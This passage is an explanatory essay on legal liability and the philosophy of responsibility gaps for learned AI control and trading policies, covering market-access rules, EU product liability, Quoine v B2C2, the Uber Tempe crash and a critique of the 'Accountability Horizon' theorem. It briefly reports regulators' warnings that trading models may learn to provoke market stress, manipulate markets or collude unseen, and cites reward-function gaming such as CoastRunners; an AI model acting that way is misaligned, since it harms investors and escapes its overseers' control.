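These rules would have addressed most of what went wrong at Knight Capital, but the power to cancel orders would not have removed the positions Knight had already built up. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

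In the United States, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these systems, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

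The market access rule limits the orders a policy can send, regardless of how the policy chose them, so it is easy to apply to a neural network. FINRA is the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. Since 2017 it has required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a firm's algorithms for trading shares to register as traders, so that at least someone is accountable for the design.

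RTS 6 and the registration rule both depend on changes coming in identifiable versions, and a policy that learns during trading doesn't have obvious ones. If it makes 10,000 small adjustments in a week, none of them may be a substantial update, although together they could amount to a new strategy. The firm could freeze the policy between weekly approvals, much as Nasdaq does with M-ELO. The test for unintended behaviour is also harder to apply when nobody specified the behaviour, so a firm would have to test for unacceptable outcomes instead.

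### What have regulators said about learning systems?

Financial regulators have begun to describe the particular risks of learned policies, but they have mostly relied on existing rules. In *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then act to make such periods more likely. It also warned that the models might manipulate markets or collude without their managers intending or knowing it.

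FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents, because an agent might optimize them in ways that harm investors or markets. The CoastRunners example shows the same problem. The report restates firms' existing duties and doesn't create new ones.

Competition authorities may also use existing law in new ways. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines on dominant firms suggest that algorithms may lead the Commission to find silent coordination more often, according to Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct*.

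### Who pays when a product causes harm?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive counts software as a product, including AI software, whether it comes in a machine or over the internet. It doesn't cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

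A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so arguing that the policy learned the behaviour by itself is a weak defence.

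Manufacturers normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they placed the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was under their control. So a manufacturer that leaves online learning switched on and continues to manage it can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose in a later version. The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer gives up control and the policy continues to learn from the customer's data. The claimant could argue that the learning rule was defective from the start.

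Another defence is that the state of scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. For learned policies, much depends on how specifically the court describes the defect. Nobody had predicted KataGo's vulnerability to a ring of stones, but Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent to look for weaknesses. A manufacturer that never ran such a search would probably find it hard to claim that the weakness was undiscoverable.

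### Proof without opening the network

A person injured by a neural network can't be expected to explain its parameters to a judge. The Directive deals with this in several steps:

1. If the claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a learned policy this could include logs, test results and training records.
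2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult because of its technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

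The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Good logs would help, so companies have a reason to keep them even where the AI Act doesn't apply. In effect, the law shifts the difficulty of explaining an opaque policy from the injured person to the company that chose to sell it.

However, the Directive allows only individuals to claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, or for pure financial loss, which means losing money without any injury or damage. These exclusions rule out claims for most of the harm that cooling and trading policies are likely to do.

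### Fault in Europe and the United States

Outside the Directive, European claimants must rely on contracts or national rules on fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If a learned policy damages a company's equipment, EU law therefore doesn't help the company with the hardest part of its case, connecting a person's careless decision to an action the policy took months later.

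US law has no single equivalent of the Directive, since product liability is mostly state law. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. For a learned policy, the careless act might be training it in a bad simulator, skipping tests, or ignoring alarms. If the developer took reasonable care, the claim fails, even if the policy behaved strangely.

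In a product claim over a design, courts in many US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. That alternative could be a shield, an independent thermometer or a slower rate of change, and an expert can explain any of these to a jury. The claimant doesn't have to say what parameters the network should have had, which would be difficult. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed so far as they concerned defects in its app.

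US courts also generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses in product cases. But companies can often claim for damage to property other than the product itself, a claim the EU Directive rules out. If a faulty controller destroys a separate chiller, the company that owns it may have a product claim in the United States but would have none under the Directive.

### Whose knowledge counts? Quoine v B2C2

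Some disputes depend on what a party knew, which is awkward when a machine made the deal. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems stopped its own program from placing orders, and the market emptied. B2C2's algorithm then used its fallback price and offered to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's platform was forcing some customers to close their positions at the best available price, so B2C2's offers went through.

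Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he had known that such an offer could succeed only through a mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit one. They found that he hadn't, so Quoine had broken its contract.

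This reasoning worked because the program was *deterministic*, meaning it did only what its programmer had told it to do. A person had typed in the number 10 and could testify about why. With a learned policy, nobody would have chosen the price. If the policy had learned that absurdly high offers sometimes succeed when the order book is empty, its programmer could truthfully say that she knew only the reward, which was profit.

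A court could ask what the people who tested and approved the policy had seen. If they released the policy after a test report showed it making 250-fold offers in an empty market, they knew enough. But if the court asks only about actual knowledge, a firm is better off not running that test. The court could remove this advantage by asking what a careful developer would have found out, though it would then be judging the developer's care instead of anyone's state of mind.

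Lord Mance's dissent offered an approach that would apply more easily to learned policies. He thought the court should consider how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have recognized a fundamental error at once. This test works the same way for a person, a fixed program or a neural network. Its disadvantage is that traders can't rely fully on completed deals, which matters a great deal in a fast market.

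### Moving responsibility from driver to company

The UK has tried a different solution for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can get authorization only if it can drive itself legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company, which the Act calls the *authorised self-driving entity*, must also take responsibility for the vehicle.

The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. They remain responsible for duties such as insurance, and they must take over if the car issues a proper request with enough notice. If no one in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator must supervise the journey.

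Regulators can fine the company, demand changes or suspend the authorization. The company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information, and senior managers may be guilty too. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays injured people before blame is settled, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which could be the manufacturer. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

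The government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works. Its main advantage is that everyone knows before the journey which company is responsible for the driving. No similar rule assigns responsibility for a cooling plant, so the supplier, the integrator and the owner can each blame the others. But cars are a relatively easy case, because governments already approve vehicles, license drivers and require insurance. A similar scheme for industrial policies would need an authority able to judge whether a policy is safe enough for a particular plant.

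### A cooling policy damages a plant

Suppose a data centre in Germany buys a learned cooling policy in 2028. After retraining, the policy starts and stops a compressor forty times a day. The shield checks only temperatures, so it allows every start. The compressor breaks apart, a leak injures a technician, and the outage costs the data centre's customers €2 million.

A regulator would first have to decide whether the policy was high-risk. The supplier would say that the policy's purpose was to save electricity. The regulator could answer that the policy's failure had endangered someone's health, and that a shield that did not detect wear gave no real protection. If the regulator won the argument and the data centre was a designated critical entity, the supplier would have to meet the duties on logs, oversight and continued learning, and could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its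 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Any fine would go to the state, not to the technician or the owner.

Compensation depends on the type of loss:

| Loss | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The technician's injury | Product claim against the supplier, without proof of fault, besides any workplace insurance | Workers' compensation from the employer, and possibly a product or negligence claim against the supplier |
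| The compressor, worth €400,000 | Not covered by the Directive; contract or national fault rules | Contract, or possibly a product claim if the compressor counts as separate property |
| The customers' €2 million | Their contracts with the data centre | Mostly their contracts with the data centre |

The contract between the supplier and the data centre will probably decide who pays for the compressor. Suppliers usually limit their liability, so the data centre may recover only part of the cost or nothing. Its claim is even weaker if it retrained the policy itself or ignored an alarm about the number of starts. The technician is in the best position, and could request the retraining records as evidence that the supplier never tested for wear.

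### A trading policy disrupts a market

Suppose an investment firm's policy has learned to sell quickly when prices start to fall. One morning its orders push a share's price down 8% in two minutes. The price recovers, but by then other investors have sold at the bottom and lost €30 million in total.

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply, because trading isn't a listed use. Under the EU trading rules, a regulator would ask for the test results, the name of the person who approved the latest version, the limits in force and the times of the alerts. It could penalize the firm for weak controls without finding out why the policy sold. It could also investigate market manipulation. The EU's administrative rules on manipulation cover misleading signals and abnormal prices and don't always require intent, so the firm could be liable even though the policy can't intend anything. The EU's minimum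 rules on criminal manipulation do require intent.

In the United States, the SEC would begin with the broker's market access controls. If each order was within its limits and the harm came from the sequence of orders, the broker might still have complied. The SEC would then have to show that the controls as a whole were not reasonably designed.

The investors would find it much harder to get their money back. Their loss is purely financial, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't help, and most of them had no contract with the firm. US investors who sue for market manipulation generally have to prove intent or recklessness. The exchange may cancel some trades under its own rules on obvious errors, but an 8% fall may not be extreme enough. If it isn't, the investors still bear the €30 million loss, even if the regulator fines the firm.

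## Can an outcome be nobody's fault?

An outcome can be nobody's fault, but rarely just because a policy learned its behaviour. A harm is nobody's fault if everyone involved took reasonable care, and that can happen with ordinary machines too. Some philosophers think learning machines create a more troubling case, a *responsibility gap*, in which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can be blamed only if they could have predicted the particular harmful action, or whether it is enough that they could have predicted the kind of harm.

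### Matthias's argument from learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the way people divide responsibility for an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If you burn down your house with a normal candle, it's your fault, but if the candle explodes, it's the manufacturer's. Matthias argues that learning upsets this arrangement:

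1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control.
2. When a machine learns, especially while in use, its maker can no longer predict or control its particular actions.
3. The operator often can't either, because the machine has better information or acts too fast for anyone to supervise.
4. So nobody has enough knowledge and control, and blaming anyone would be unfair.

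The argument also assumes that nobody can blame the machine itself. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but not that nobody will ever wait half an hour. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error during use. He also thinks society can't realistically give up these machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

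The second premise is much weaker for a frozen policy, because engineers can test its behaviour before release. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although a court can make a manufacturer pay without finding anyone at fault.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons and drew a stronger conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could fairly stand trial instead:

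- *The programmers* may be to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work.
- *The commander* accepts the risk of stray shells when ordering artillery to fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets.
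- *The machine* is a suitable target for punishment only if it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will.

In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Without that requirement, a killing that was nobody's fault would still be terrible, but it wouldn't by itself justify a ban.

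Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. If something has little or no autonomy, he blames whoever put it in place. A cooling policy that minimizes an engineer's formula fits that description much more clearly than a weapon that might seek revenge. So even if Sparrow is right about future weapons, his argument doesn't show that nobody is responsible for what today's plant controllers do.

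Other writers would make some machines answerable without asking whether they can suffer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point to maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship and a court can sell it if the owner doesn't pay. They suggest that courts could similarly seize the money of an AI agent whose owner is dead or untraceable. That could help compensate victims, but it isn't needed for a cooling plant, whose owner is easy to find.

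### How much knowledge and control does blame require?

Matthias is surely right that blame requires some knowledge and some control, but his argument depends on setting a high standard for both. A driver who speeds through a town at night doesn't know whom he will hit, or where. We still blame him, because he knew what kind of harm he might cause and could have slowed down.

The people behind a learned policy can often foresee a type of failure without predicting each instance. An engineer who omits compressor wear from a cooling policy's reward can foresee that the policy may wear out the compressor, even if she can't predict forty starts on a particular Tuesday. Foreseeing the type of failure seems enough for blame if the risk was serious and a reasonable precaution would have reduced it.

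Judging fault by whether a type of failure was foreseeable doesn't work if the type is too broad, since anyone can foresee that something might go wrong. KataGo's developers don't deserve blame for missing the ring attack, but a firm would deserve blame if it let a similar policy trade against hostile competitors without looking for weaknesses or setting limits.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility a red herring, citing evidence from cognitive science that people face very similar problems in knowing and controlling what they themselves do. If people are still responsible for their ordinary conduct despite imperfect self-knowledge, the maker of a policy shouldn't automatically be excused for not fully understanding it.

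The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim about control. He argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do because they are in command, even though they don't choose each target. The argument seems stronger for learned policies used in industry, because the company also sets the limits they work within.

A defender of Matthias could reply that this is control over the wrong thing, because a manager who can only run the policy or shut the plant has little control over any particular valve movement. But the manager can still be to blame for running the policy if doing so was reckless. Matthias accepts something similar in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may matter more than the lift's last action.

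People can also accept responsibility in advance. In Britain, a company must do this before its vehicle may drive itself. This settles who must answer for a harm, and perhaps who must pay, but it doesn't make the company blameworthy for a harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Similarly, a person who guarantees a friend's loan may have to repay it without having done anything wrong. Accepting responsibility also means little if the person has no power over the system. If a company asks a night-shift operator to sign for a policy she can't change, her signature only gives the company someone to blame.

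Some harms will still be nobody's fault. A supplier may test a policy properly, an installer may fit a suitable shield, and the plant may train its operators, but their reasonable choices can still combine to cause a failure that nobody had reason to look for. Matthias himself describes a blameless accident that involves no learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, the vehicle is lost in a sandstorm, and society bears the loss.

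### Is the gap real, and should anyone mind?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts writers on the subject into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they are a real problem.

Tigard (2020) doubts that technology creates a gap in responsibility. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* describes responsibility as a flexible set of practices that includes demanding explanations and changes in behaviour as well as assigning blame. His companion paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, focuses on the demand for answers. If a policy overheats a server room, for example, the owner can ask why the supplier chose that reward and who approved the release. Those questions have answers even if nobody can explain the policy's last action.

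This is a good reason not to give up on accountability just because a network is opaque. But the supplier might answer every question honestly and show that its engineers were careful. The owner would then have an explanation but nobody to blame, which is the situation that worried Matthias.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines may create responsibility gaps but argues that they need not be a problem. In its favour, compensation schemes can pay victims, and liability without fault can give companies a reason to prevent harm, so it isn't obvious what finding a culprit would add. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody.

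Whether Champagne is right depends on what "gap" means. If it means that someone ought to be responsible but isn't, a gap is a problem by definition. If it only means that no one is to blame, people can reasonably accept some gaps, as they do with the vehicle on Mars. Champagne's argument therefore doesn't show that every blameless harm is a problem. But compensation doesn't fully replace blame, since a victim may want someone to admit a wrong as well as pay for it.

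John Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that machines can relieve people of some choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. An example might be a grid company that lets a learned policy decide which of two districts loses electricity in a heatwave. But the company wouldn't deserve that relief if it had caused the shortage by neglecting its equipment.

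### Blame is not the only thing that can go missing

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that Matthias was describing a gap in moral culpability, which is only one kind of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. The examples here imagine that a learned policy let a hospital's server room overheat:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
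|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every engineer took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own part to those affected | The operator can't tell the doctors why the cooling slowed |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to a public body | The hospital's director can't answer the health ministry because the supplier won't share its logs |
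| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The supplier and the hospital each assume that the other is watching the temperature |

These gaps need different remedies. Better logs could help the director answer the ministry even if nobody deserves blame. OpenAI's parliamentary testimony about the Medicare breach, for example, gave a public account without any finding of blame. The hospital could close the gap in active responsibility by dividing duties clearly before anything goes wrong.

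Danaher has also described a *retribution gap*. When something causes terrible harm, people often want to punish someone, but a machine isn't a suitable target and perhaps no human deserves the punishment either. One danger is that people will find a scapegoat.

### The operator in the Uber crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they only partly controlled. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

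The best-known possible example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an automated Uber test car hit her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car and was supposed to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

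The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response for one second. The engineers had added the delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

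The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as contributing factors. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Vasquez was the only person charged. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

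Vasquez and Uber were both at fault. Vasquez had a working brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had given one person a long, monotonous watching task, which people are known to do badly, and had removed other protections that might have made up for a lapse. The case fits Elish's idea because the criminal consequences fell so unevenly on the two.

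A plant could create the same arrangement by making an operator sign off on all 288 of a policy's daily settings.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is a standard meant to prevent both responsibility gaps and this kind of scapegoating. It became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
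- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Its designers wanted it to avoid people, but it didn't respond properly to a person who crossed in an unexpected place. Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers understood the one-second delay but weren't in the car. Vasquez, the operator in the car, was not in a good position to make up for the software's limits. To satisfy the tracing condition, a company would have to identify someone who understood the whole arrangement, including the operator's likely inattention, and had the authority to change it.

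Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A cooling policy that runs unattended at night could meet both if it reliably responded to safety and wear as well as electricity use, and if an engineer understood its limits and accepted responsibility for its release. A policy could also fail both even if a person had to approve its every action. But the conditions don't determine whose reasons should count when people disagree. The owner may want lower bills while the technician wants fewer compressor starts, and a policy can't fully satisfy both.

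Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, propose to stop talking about responsibility gaps. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. In their view, the real danger is a machine that is riskier than morality allows. They call this a *control gap*.

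Suppose the highest acceptable risk of a dangerous failure is 1 in 10,000 a day, and a policy's actual risk is 1 in 1,000. The policy has a control gap from its first day, even if it runs for a year without an accident. A policy that meets the standard may still cause harm, and that harm might be nobody's fault. Judging a policy by its risk is useful to engineers because they can estimate the risk and reduce it before anyone gets hurt. The main difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with those who benefit from it.

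A control gap also doesn't settle who was at fault. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), a later paper by Veluwenkamp, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. It makes sense to separate problems of knowledge from problems of control. Somebody can be at fault without investigators ever finding out who, for example because the company lost its logs.

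### Does the Accountability Horizon prove that gaps are unavoidable?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove mathematically that some systems leave responsibility that nobody can bear. They study groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, one trading policy might place orders, a second might respond to them, and a human trader might then change the limits on the first. An accountability framework gives each agent a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and must satisfy four axioms:

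- *Attributability*: an agent gets a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: an agent's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the agent knew and did.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers. *Executive autonomy* measures how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and *epistemic autonomy* measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in loops that include people, and let k be the number of agents, human and artificial, in the smallest such loop. The proof then runs as follows:

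1. For some outcomes, only the k agents in the loop have any effect, so only they can receive shares.
2. Each of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − Λ, so no share can be larger than that.
3. Their shares therefore add up to at most k(1 − Λ), but completeness requires exactly 1. This is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/k.

The threshold is 1/2 for two agents, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten. With three agents and Λ = 0.7, each agent's share can be at most 0.3, so at least 0.1 of the responsibility remains unassigned.

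The result comes from capping each share while requiring the shares to add up to the whole. With the cap in place, the shares fall short, just as three people who can each pay at most €30 can't settle a €100 bill. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. The important question is therefore whether the cap is right.

One problem is that it treats the probability of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger once, killing the stranger. Almost everyone would say he is fully responsible. But he could foresee the death only with a probability of 1/6, so on this view his share of the responsibility can't exceed 1/6, and the other five-sixths belong to nobody.

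The axioms conflict in this example even though it involves no AI and no loop. The example therefore also contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold and in systems without such loops. Their argument assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, but here they add up to less.

The step that sets the cap at 1 − Λ also looks wrong. Suppose a policy with an autonomy score of 1 privately chooses one of 20 equally likely fan settings, 19 of which would overheat the room. Nobody else can predict which setting it will choose. The cap is zero, which implies that nobody can foresee the result. But anyone who knows the plant can foresee a 95% chance of overheating. An intermediate formula in the appendix includes the outcome's general probability, but the final cap omits it without a good reason. Tibebu and Shemtaga, like Matthias,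 infer too quickly that a harm is unforeseeable because the action that causes it is unpredictable.

The theorem also counts shares that go to software. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's medical example, a diagnostic program, a treatment program and one physician form a loop with Λ = 0.175. The physician's share can be at most 0.825, so at least 0.175 must go to the programs. They classify this system as governable, but a patient can't get compensation or an apology from a treatment program.

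The threshold could also encourage bad designs. A three-agent loop with Λ = 0.7 exceeds its limit of 2/3. Adding a person who does little more than pass on messages would make it a four-agent loop, with a limit of 3/4. The system would then count as governable, even though the new person might be only a moral crumple zone.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that transparency can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But by their definition, transparency lowers epistemic autonomy, so it can help even in their model. If better forecasts cut epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7 for an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.9, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.63, below the threshold for three agents.

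They tested the theorem only on synthetic cases. In their main experiment, they generated 3,000 random systems and found unassigned responsibility in every system above the threshold that contained a suitable loop and in none below it. This was bound to happen, because the formula for unassigned responsibility becomes positive exactly at the threshold. They accept that the tests check only the model's internal consistency. In a worked example, a trading system scores 0.621 against a threshold of 0.667, but they chose its autonomy values instead of measuring them at a real firm.

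The theorem doesn't apply to shared liability, because shared liability doesn't give each party a separate, capped share. Under *joint and several liability*, a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. If three firms together cause €900,000 of damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that firm can then seek contributions from the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for handling systems above their threshold. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and concede that the impossibility result no longer holds if the requirement to have caused the harm applies only to the group as a whole.

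Leaving part of the responsibility unassigned raises the threshold but does not remove it. If the shares need only add up to γ, the threshold for k agents becomes 1 − γ/k. For three agents and γ = 0.8, it rises from 0.67 to 0.73, so a system at 0.7 now falls below it. Joint liability has no such limit, but it only determines who pays, and the firm that pays the €900,000 may have been the least careless of the three.
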